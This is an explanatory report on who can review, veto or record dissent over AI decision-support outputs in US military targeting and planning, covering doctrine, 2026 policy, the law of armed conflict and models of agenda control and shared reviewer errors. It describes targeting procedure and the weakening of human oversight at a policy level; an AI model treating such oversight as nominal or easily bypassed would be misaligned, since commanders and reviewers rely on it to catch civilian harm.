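# Human review and veto points over military AI decision support

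## How military plans and targets are reviewed, and where AI enters

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, ranking the choices and matching each one with a weapon or other means of affecting it. Military planning is the wider work of deciding how a force will carry out a mission. In the US armed forces, a staff of officers, analysts and lawyers prepares proposals for both, and a commander decides on them. Staffs have used software for this for decades, and some of it now relies on AI. An AI decision support system uses AI to give a military decision-maker analyses, predictions or recommendations, while a person formally decides. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, targeting and command software made by the company Palantir. It is used in every combatant command (the headquarters that direct US operations, mostly by region), according to Bloomberg Government's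 *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

A review chain consists of the people who must examine a target or plan before anyone acts on it, and their powers differ considerably. A person or body at a veto point can block the target or plan. An adviser can urge the decision-maker to stop, but the decision-maker may go ahead anyway. Documented dissent is a recorded objection that doesn't block the target or plan but may matter a great deal to later decision-makers or investigators who find it. When officials say that lawyers or intelligence agencies "reviewed" a strike, the word could cover any of these.

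### One target through the targeting cycle

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the targeting procedure for operations in which several military services fight together. The procedure has six phases, which can overlap and repeat. Commanders must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) refers to an update with 50 revised definitions, but the 2018 edition is still the only public one, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni.

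Suppose analysts suspect that a fuel depot on the edge of a town is supplying enemy tanks. The depot also sells fuel to the town. In phase 1, before anyone has looked at the depot, the joint force commander (the officer in charge of the whole operation) sets objectives and priorities within guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense. The commander also decides who else may validate targets and approve target lists. If the objectives give no reason to attack fuel supplies, no one should propose the depot as a target.

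Phase 2 is target development. Analysts study the whole fuel system, from wells and refineries to pipelines and storage, to work out what this depot contributes to it. They ask how soon its loss would affect the front, how fast the enemy could repair the damage, and what reserves the enemy holds. They compile an electronic folder on the depot, and once the folder meets a set standard, the depot joins a list of candidate targets. Analysts have no authority to forbid a strike, but a candidate they never finish developing will not normally get much further. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a newly disclosed Pentagon manual on this stage, in which the Joint Chiefs warned that careless target development could, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

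Target vetting, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff make optional, comes next. It checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, and the agencies that take part include the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the CIA. The commander asks for vetting where the risk of misidentifying a target is high, or where a site may serve both soldiers and civilians, as the depot does. The Joint Chiefs argue that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take their attention from the riskiest cases. The agencies' reply is advice, so the commander keeps the authority to strike the depot even if an agency answers that it looks mainly civilian. The agencies should get a second chance to raise their concerns before the strike, at a coordination board or a similar meeting, especially if much time has passed. A reply filed in the target folder also becomes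 a documented objection.

Target validation determines whether striking a target is lawful and serves the commander's aims. A validation board or similar body applies the law of war, the commander's guidance and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that set when and how US forces may fight. If the target passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list with conditions such as a ban on a certain munition. Validation is a veto point, since a target that fails does not go forward as valid. The commander has final responsibility for validation and can delegate it, so the veto belongs to the commander and the board is not an outside check. A separate no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places, and a commander who wants to strike something on it must first request its removal from the list.

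Military lawyers, led in each command by the staff judge advocate, advise commanders throughout the process. They review the choice of targets and forces for legal compliance, and the Joint Chiefs want commanders to consult them at every level. A commander can overrule a lawyer without violating the targeting procedure, though acting on that decision may violate the law.

In phase 3, planners match weapons to the depot's weak points, a task known as weaponeering, and trained staff estimate the harm to civilians. The estimate informs the commander's judgment of proportionality, the legal rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The Joint Chiefs do not allow the casualty figure alone to determine that judgment. If the expected harm exceeds criteria set by the combatant command, the depot is referred to the Secretary of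 Defense or the President for approval. This gives civilian leaders a veto, but the referral depends on an estimate from the command's own staff. If the staff miss the families living next to the depot, the decision may never reach those leaders.

In phase 4, the commander decides on a list of targets. Subordinate commands and staffs nominate validated targets, planners merge the nominations into a ranked draft, and the commander approves the draft, rejects it or approves it with changes. The draft may hold more targets than the force can attack in the period. In that case, a line across the list marks roughly how many targets the available aircraft and munitions can cover, so the depot's rank matters almost as much as whether it is on the list.

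In phase 5, the strike, the unit plans its mission, confirms the target again and can still cancel. If it becomes apparent that the depot is no longer a lawful objective, the law of war requires anyone conducting the attack to cancel or suspend it, but they can judge this only from the information that reaches them. In phase 6, the staff assesses the damage, including harm to civilians, and may recommend another attack. This assessment can only affect later strikes.

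The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which allows more time. For targets that turn up during the current day's operations, staffs use dynamic targeting, which has six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The same general standards apply, with less detail on each target. Operations personnel validate targets during the fourth step. An aircraft that carries both the sensors and the weapons may complete the first five steps by itself, after a coordination and approval process that the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "much abbreviated."

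Many people review the depot as a target, but only the commander, those acting on the commander's authority, and the civilian leaders above the commander can veto it, while the agencies and lawyers can only try to persuade them.

### One plan through a staff

Targets are chosen to support a plan, which has its own review. The Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains American targeting staff, divides joint planning into seven steps in its student guide. In the first step, the President, the Secretary of Defense or the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff starts planning. In the second, mission analysis, the commander's staff works out what tasks the mission involves and proposes a mission statement for the commander to approve.

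The staff then develops courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission, to present to the commander alongside the others. For the strait, these might be to escort convoys, to destroy the missile batteries on the coast or to seize an island. According to the school's guide, staffs usually develop no more than three, to concentrate their effort. In the fourth step, the staff wargames each option by talking or playing through every critical event as action, reaction and counteraction, and asks whether the option is feasible and acceptable.

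The staff then compares the options against criteria that it and the commander have set. The Joint Targeting School insists that this comparison is subjective and that staffs should not turn it into "a mathematical equation". The staff needs to be able to explain to the commander why it prefers one option. In the sixth step, it briefs the commander and recommends an option, ideally with all the principal staff directors and subordinate commanders in the room, and the commander chooses. The seventh step turns the choice into a detailed plan or order.

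The staff's formal role is to advise, but it has more power in practice because an option it drops in the third or fourth step may never reach the commander. An officer who dislikes the recommended option can object at the briefing but cannot block the choice, and there is no record of the objection unless someone writes it down. The commander can reject every option and send the staff back to work.

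Above the commander, the planning system centres on exchanges between the Secretary of Defense and the heads of the combatant commands, which help the Secretary and the President decide when, where and how to commit forces. They can decline a plan that a commander has approved. Once they accept it, the targeting cycle starts from the plan's objectives and priorities. If the commander chose to destroy the coastal batteries, for example, the trucks that fuel them become worth finding, but the depot may be of no interest if he chose the convoys.

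### Where AI now works

Software in targeting is not new. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program follows fixed rules and returns the same answer for the same input, and an officer can check that answer by hand. Machine-learning systems instead extract patterns from large amounts of data, and a reviewer often cannot retrace how they got from input to output. The reviewer can still look for independent evidence that the output is right.

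In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff classed targeting automation as "decision support technology" and encouraged commanders to automate steps of the targeting cycle where possible, while maintaining due diligence in analysis. Much of the attraction is speed. The stated aim in the foreword to *Joint Planning*, their companion publication on plans, is to develop tools that speed up the review of plans as well as their development and refinement.

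Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, sorts the uses of decision support into descriptive (organising what sensors have collected), predictive (estimating what is likely to happen) and prescriptive (advising on what to do). Descriptive uses belong mostly to target development. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Palantir's MetaConstellation, partly from Palantir's own account. It fuses data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Image-recognition models then pick out vehicles, structures and changes in terrain, and language software searches text for signs of hostile actors and their intentions. For the depot, such software might find tanker trucks in satellite images and connect them with intercepted messages about a tank unit.

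Detection of this sort is far more relevant to vetting than to validation. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports a panel at which Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross distinguished recognising the shape of a tank from judging whether an attack on that tank, at that moment, is lawful. The legal judgment depends on context, including which civilians are nearby. A system's accuracy at recognising tanks therefore does not indicate how many of its proposals a validation board should approve.

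AI also nominates and ranks targets. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines the Israel Defense Forces' reported use of such systems since October 2023 and argues that they increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. In the US cycle, the validation board and the commander would then review a list that AI had helped to compile and rank. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that in phase 3, decision support can calculate the likely effects of particular weapons.

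For whole plans, Wood and colleagues describe systems that generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, and vendors advertise large language models (the technology behind chatbots) as able to draft the briefings. On the panel that Woodcock reports, Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, considered current systems much better at improving a picture of the battlefield than at suggesting actions. When software only reports what it has detected, people later in the process have a chance to catch its errors, but they have much less chance when it selects an action. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies military human-machine teams, pointed out that the software's design also matters. Users are better placed to criticise software that sets out several options, with the case for and against each, than software that shows only its highest-scoring option.

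These uses leave everyone's formal power to refuse intact, but they change the material that people with that power review and how long they have to review it. Nadibaidze and colleagues are therefore wary of the word "support", which implies that the software strengthens human judgment, when in many cases it appears to weaken it.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Decision support software has no such connection to a weapon. A person has to turn its output into action, as the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska put it on the panel in Woodcock. The same image-recognition model could be part of an autonomous weapon if it steers a munition onto whatever it recognises, or decision support if it displays its results to an analyst. The legal and practical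 difference is the human step between recognition and force, and if that step is reduced to a click, the two work in much the same way in practice.

Bode explains the usual terms, which describe the human's role by its place in a decision loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until an operator authorises it, for instance by picking a target from a list. With a human on the loop, the system can find targets and fire by itself while an operator supervises, perhaps with a limited time in which to veto. With the human off the loop, the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets without oversight. A tired or overloaded operator is a much greater danger on the loop than in the loop, because the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Bode doubts that having a human in the loop guarantees much, because someone who joins at the very end, after others have chosen the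 data and the software has narrowed the options, may give only an appearance of control.

Two habits affect whether human review adds anything. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an analyst might accept the label "military" on a row of tankers when a second photograph would have shown that they were the town's delivery trucks. Bode calls it one of the best-documented biases in this area and notes that it grows under pressure and stress, both common in war. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. An officer who saw the software mistake a bus for a missile launcher last week might dismiss its correct warning that people are living beside the depot.

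Reviewers can accept bad machine proposals or reject good ones, which makes approval rates hard to interpret. A staff that accepts nearly every proposal may have excellent software or inattentive reviewers, and one that rejects a third of them may be careful or merely suspicious. Someone has to check how often the machine was right to tell the difference.

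## What doctrine, law and policy say about who can refuse

The review steps for the fuel depot come from general targeting procedure, and they apply whether an analyst or a program proposed the depot. The United States also has rules specifically for machines in war, which create new powers of refusal, but nearly all of these powers concern weapons. An officer can refuse a target suggested by AI decision support software on the same authority, and with the same limits, as a target suggested by a colleague.

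### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let the people who use them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not promise that a person will approve every attack. However, Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report from May 2026, quotes a Pentagon official who maintained that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop.

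The Congressional Research Service, in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), reads the phrase differently. In its reading, a commander exercises human judgment by assessing the area and deciding to send in the weapon, even if the weapon then operates by itself. The directive supports that reading because it includes an approval process for autonomous weapons. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also says that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to news reports. An "appropriate" level of judgment still has no clear definition, as Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the term gives little help to an operator who wants to refuse a target.

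The directive does contain veto points, but they come much earlier. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. The weapon needs approval again before it goes to the forces, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. A refusal by any of these officials should stop the weapon. They must review it again if a later version has substantially different algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets.

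Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a human operator has selected, and certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. A program relying on an exemption should document why it qualifies. When officials do conduct the review, they judge a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it, and do not review individual targets such as the fuel depot.

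The directive does not cover decision support, because it applies to autonomous functions in weapon systems and excludes other systems. Software might find the depot, rank it highly and suggest a guided missile, and the commander might agree. The missile would then count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, so it would need no senior review. The software would not need one either, because it is not a weapon. Ordinary rules on buying and testing equipment would still apply to both.

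Looser rules do cover decision support. In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted ethical principles for all of the department's AI. Personnel are to exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care, and engineers are to build systems that people can disengage or deactivate if the systems show unintended behaviour. But the principles do not assign anyone to switch off a faulty targeting program. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six related tenets for responsible AI. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, points out that the memo is not a department instruction, although the department has signalled that its staff should implement it. An officer could cite the memo in support of a refusal, but would need another source of authority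 to refuse.

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information. Under section 251 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024, the Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons. Section 1066 of the next year's act requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Members can use what they learn to press the department or cut its funds, but neither section gives anyone the power to refuse a weapon or a target. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability. A Senate bill still pending in summer 2026 would write much of the directive into law.

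### New policy in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon has put far more effort into speeding up the use of AI than into deciding who may refuse what an AI proposes. In a January memo, the department announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force across all its components. On 9 January Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth also required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang took this to mean that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. If it drops them, an officer who objects to a use of AI will have to argue that it is illegal, which is much harder than pointing to a policy against it.

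President Trump signed a broader order on 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system on which the forces depend. The systems must also be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action as needed, but the memorandum does not specify who must have the power to do so. Its reliance on the chain of command protects the commander's veto from interference by a supplier but gives no new powers to a lawyer or analyst who works for the commander.

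Commanders remain accountable under the memorandum "at every level of command", but that passage is about privacy and civil liberties and does not mention targets. Like many presidential orders, the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. It also rescinds the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and the associated guidance.

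Trump gave the Secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. If it did, the Secretary had to inform the defence committees, but not necessarily the public. The instruction refers to AI systems in general, so an update could in principle extend to decision support. It could also loosen the existing approvals for weapons.

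A policy can also make refusal harder without taking the power away. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone equipment to the forces faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request must provide a signed explanation, which goes to a joint task force. Officials must record and escalate any denial they cannot settle quickly. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Non-weapon equipment, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review.

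The signed explanation documents dissent and might help a later investigator. But the reported rules do not require an explanation from an official who approves a request, which gives a busy official a reason to approve. The memo covers equipment rather than targets, but a commander would create the same incentive by requiring a validation board to give written reasons only when it rejected a target.

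### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, so outsiders know it through Bloomberg, which reviewed the text. The Straits Times published Bloomberg's story as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

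The change would matter most when reviewers do nothing. Under the current procedure, if the validation board does not get to the depot today, the depot does not go forward as a valid target. If software starts the process and people only monitor it, the depot may go forward unless someone notices the problem and objects in time. The board could have the same formal veto in both cases, but it would have to be much more alert to use it in the second. How worrying this is depends on what "actions" covers, which Bloomberg's account does not specify. Letting software open a target folder automatically is a much smaller step than letting it release a weapon.

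The chapter is also a forecast. Nothing in Bloomberg's report suggests that commanders have lost their authority over target lists. They remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tools they use. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but contains none.

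In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a fuller version of the Bloomberg story, a Pentagon official maintains that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This leaves officials to decide which decisions are critical. The statement may well be accurate for present systems, and it is compatible with a doctrine that expects future ones to work differently.

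Bloomberg did not report whether target vetting is still optional in the new edition. If it is, a commander can accept a software-identified target without asking the intelligence agencies to check it. The new doctrine suggests that AI may quickly corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms. A busy commander might treat this comparison as a substitute for vetting, but an analyst at another agency may know something about the depot that the sensors cannot detect.

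### The duty to refuse under the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every attack, whether or not AI was involved. Its rules on precautions are set out most fully in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified, though American forces accept similar duties. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm as far as feasible, and refrain from any attack that would break the rule of proportionality.

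If a commander concludes that the depot is civilian, or that too many families live beside it, these duties require the commander to reject the target, however highly the software ranks it. But Lyngaas reports that the law, while holding commanders responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences, sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A commander may therefore rely on software at every step, as long as the resulting attack meets the general rules.

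Other people in the review chain have less power to refuse. Under the Protocol, states must make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, which gives lawyers a right to take part but no veto. Soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. American military law presumes that other orders are lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys one does so at their own risk. The duty to disobey is therefore a poor safeguard against a bad AI proposal. If the software wrongly labels the depot as military, a pilot who sees only the label has no reason to think the order to strike it is unlawful. An analyst who doubts the label can report those doubts and urge the commander to wait, but the law of armed conflict gives analysts no general power to delay a strike.

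Governments have more freedom to refuse than individual officers do. In a coalition, a government can keep its own aircraft out of the attack on the depot even if its partners consider the attack lawful. Refusing to take part does not remove the depot from the target list, so another member may still strike it.

Much depends on what is "feasible", which roughly means what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Lyngaas reports that retired General Michael Kurilla, who ran the US bombing campaign against Iran in 2025, said his command built a system able to strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, although many teams can review targets at the same time. The law does not set a minimum review time for each target. If the enemy is about to fire, a few seconds may be all that is feasible. A hasty check is harder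 to excuse when the only reason for the hurry is the pace the command has chosen.

Software can also make more checking feasible. Some of the targeting experts in Bloomberg's story hope software will automatically compare proposed targets with public sites such as Google Maps, so that a person can investigate any anomaly. Such a check takes little time, and once a force has it, a commander who skipped it would struggle to claim that verification was impractical.

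Lawyers generally judge these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have concluded at the time. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a test of this kind in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. The judges held that an attack's proportionality depends on whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A court applying this test does not judge commanders on information that emerged later, but it can still fault them for ignoring evidence they had.

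Suppose the software rates the depot as 95 per cent likely to be military and the commander approves the strike on that basis. Whether this was reasonable depends on what the figure means, how well the software had performed on similar sites, and whether the staff had other evidence. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and, by extension, on any AI system that helped produce it. The commander or their advisers need to know where the information came from, which a confidence score does not show.

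An inquiry of this kind takes place after the strike. The prospect of one may make a commander more careful, but it does not give anyone else the power to intervene. Another danger is that the standard will shift if most commanders come to accept the software's recommendations. Accepting them may then begin to look like what a reasonable commander does, and those who refuse may feel they have to justify themselves. Rejecting the software's output can also be unreasonable, for example when a commander dismisses an accurate warning that families are living beside the depot.

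### Legal review of software and the duties of its designers

A state could refuse software at the legal review stage, before it reaches a headquarters. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether decision support software needs such a review.

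The argument against requiring weapons reviews for decision support software is that a recommendation injures nobody until a person acts on it, and that armies do not review maps, radios or intelligence databases as weapons, although these also shape attacks. The argument in favour is that "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon". Software that picks out, from thousands of buildings, the few dozen that a validation board will ever consider is a large part of how the force fights. The second argument seems persuasive for systems that nominate and rank targets, but much less so for a program that only stores satellite images.

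Even so, a review of this kind would catch only some problems. The reviewers would ask whether the law forbids the software's use, but they would not look at the depot. A program with many lawful uses would probably pass, perhaps with conditions. The supplier might also retrain the model a month later. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires a new approval when the algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones, but someone still has to decide how much change is substantial.

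A more ambitious proposal would extend the duty of precaution to the people and organisations that build and buy these systems. The Protocol places the main precautions on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". This does not obviously include the engineer who chose, a year earlier, how confident the model must be before it labels a building as military, or the official who bought the system without testing it on fuel depots. Under the proposal, both would have to look for errors that endanger civilians and make sure users can see how uncertain an output is. They are often better placed than the commander to prevent a mistake, because they can examine thousands of the model's outputs while the commander sees one.

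Changing the definition of a weapon might have a similar effect. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues for treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system. Although CSIS also wants to integrate such software more fully into the armed forces, the change could, depending on its wording, bring targeting software before the senior officials who now approve autonomous weapons.

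Those who think existing law is sufficient reply that it already puts indirect pressure on designers. A state is responsible for what its forces do, and a commander who relies on untested software may fail the test of reasonableness, so both have reasons to insist on good software. If designers shared the legal duty, each person involved might find it easier to blame someone else. The official whom Lyngaas quotes similarly placed responsibility for an AI tool's lawful use with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself".

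This is a reasonable way to assign blame after a bad strike, but a weaker way to prevent one. A commander who receives the depot labelled "military", with no sign of doubt, could refuse only by guessing that the label was wrong. The Pentagon already places duties on weapon designers. Its directive requires that trained operators can easily understand a weapon's controls, that the relevant staff can audit its technologies and data sources, and that testers try it under realistic conditions. Comparable requirements seem workable for the software that proposes the targets.

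### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The new international rules under discussion are also mainly about weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. At its Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one.

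About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not affect decision support. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these weapons as ones that attack without anyone having to approve the strike. Software that recommends a target to a commander does not fit this description, because the commander has to approve the attack. If a treaty used a similar definition, a government could keep a targeting system outside it by having an operator click to approve each strike, even if the operator had neither the time nor the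 information to do anything else.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, wants a rule that would be harder to avoid: a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. If states agreed on what meaningful control requires for weapons, a government could apply the same standard to its decision support software and ask whether the officer who clicks to approve has a real chance to refuse. The reported mandate does not require the experts to consider this use of the standard, and governments have until 2028 to agree on the rules for weapons.

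## Models of review: closed menus, shared errors and limited time

An officer may have full authority to refuse a target and still have little influence over what a force attacks. Four simple models help to explain why, covering who writes the options, which mistakes reviewers share, how much time they have, and what their work costs. The worked examples use invented inputs, so the results show how the quantities depend on each other, not how any real headquarters performs.

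### Who writes the options

Agenda control is the power to choose which proposals reach the people who decide. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied it in local referendums where an agency proposes a single budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level, usually fixed by law, that may be zero. An agency that wants to spend as much as possible will ask for the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback. Voters can't hold out for the budget they would like best, because only the agency can propose one.

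The same reasoning applies to one officer reviewing one strike. Suppose the force used against the fuel depot is measured on a scale where doing nothing is 0, destroying a single pump is 2 and flattening the whole site is 8. The reviewer prefers 2 and judges every option by its distance from 2. Doing nothing is two points away, so the reviewer accepts anything up to 4, which is equally far (a tie counts as acceptance). A proposer who wants 8 therefore proposes 4 and gets it. The reviewer has an absolute veto but is no better off than with no proposal. A reviewer who could amend the proposal would cut it to 2, and the proposer would have to accept that or get nothing.

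The proposer gets more when the fallback is worse. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on a new one, although in a standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one.

In their model the proposer does not control the fallback. In a headquarters, though, the people who propose a strike often also describe what will happen without it. Suppose they warn that the depot will fuel an attack tomorrow, which makes doing nothing look as bad to the reviewer as a point at −3. That is five points from the reviewer's ideal, so the reviewer will accept anything up to 7. Accepting 7 may be sensible if the warning is true. But if it is exaggerated, the reviewer has approved nearly everything the proposer wanted because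 of a claim about inaction, which reviewers may check less carefully than claims about the target.

Adding options does not help if the same people write all of them. A staff that offers the commander options at 4, 6 and 8 has met the usual standard of up to three courses of action, but the commander in this example still chooses 4. The commander will see an option at 2 only if someone with a reason to propose it helps write the list.

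The proposer need not be cynical for this to happen. Romer and Rosenthal's typical case is a school superintendent who sincerely believes that schools need the money. Software has no preference about force, but if engineers set it to rank strikes by the damage they do to enemy fuel supplies, its proposals will resemble those of an officer who wants 8.

The proposer in this example cannot get more by proposing again. Once the reviewer has approved 4, that becomes the new fallback, and the reviewer will refuse anything higher. Legislatures are more vulnerable to repeated proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who can make a series of offers, each adapted to the result of earlier votes. When the policies differ in enough ways, the proposer gets exactly the outcome they want, whatever the starting policy, even though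 the voters anticipate the later offers. A board that votes on many features of a campaign would be closer to this case than a single officer deciding how heavily to strike one depot.

Adding vetoes does not always change the result. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The further apart the veto players' preferences are, the fewer changes they will all accept. But a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the others is "absorbed", meaning that its veto has no effect. In the depot example, with doing nothing again set at 0, giving vetoes to three more officers with ideals of 3, 5 and 7 would leave the outcome at 4, because all three prefer 4 to nothing. Giving a veto to a single officer with an ideal of 1 would halve the force used, because that officer would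 refuse anything above 2.

By this definition, the agencies and lawyers who advise an American commander are not veto players, but a validation board with delegated authority is one. But if the commander appoints like-minded officers to the board, it is absorbed and its veto will rarely matter. Agenda control also matters less when very few changes are acceptable to everyone because, as Tsebelis (2002) points out in *Veto Players*, it then makes little difference who chooses among them.

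Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, cautioned that the model he helped create puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. It assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the reviewer will accept. A real proposer has to guess, and one who asks for 6 when the limit is 4 gets nothing, so an unpredictable reviewer may receive more modest proposals. The model also assumes that the reviewer understands what each option would do, but understanding the options is often the main difficulty with AI proposals.

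### Errors that reviewers share

Suppose instead that everyone agrees on how much force to use and the danger is a factual mistake, such as a "military" label on a civilian depot. Three people check each target, and each misses 20 per cent of the errors. If their misses are independent, so that an error one reviewer overlooks is no harder for the next to spot, all three will miss only 0.8 per cent of the errors (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). This is the usual argument for a long review chain, and it is strong if the reviewers are independent.

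They often use the same database, however. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, analyse a similar problem, in which one AI system audits another that runs on the same underlying model. They adapt a formula that reliability engineers use for backup parts that can all fail from one cause:

share of errors that escape = s + (1 − s) × mᵏ

Here s is the share of errors that all the reviewers miss for a common reason, m is each reviewer's miss rate for the remaining errors, and k is the number of reviewers. If 5 per cent of errors are in data that all three reviewers trust, and each reviewer misses 20 per cent of the rest, the share they all miss is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8 per cent. That is about seven times the figure for independent reviewers, and adding reviewers barely reduces it.

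| Reviewers | Errors missed, all independent | Errors missed, 5% in shared data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 5.0% |

A fourth reviewer with a separate source is far more useful than one who reads the same folder as the other three. If the fourth reviewer works from a fresh photograph and misses 20 per cent of all errors, including those in the shared data, the total falls to about 1.2 per cent. With only the original three reviewers, correcting half of the errors in the database would lower the total to 3.3 per cent. A headquarters that wants fewer mistakes should therefore find out where its reviewers get their information before it hires more of them.

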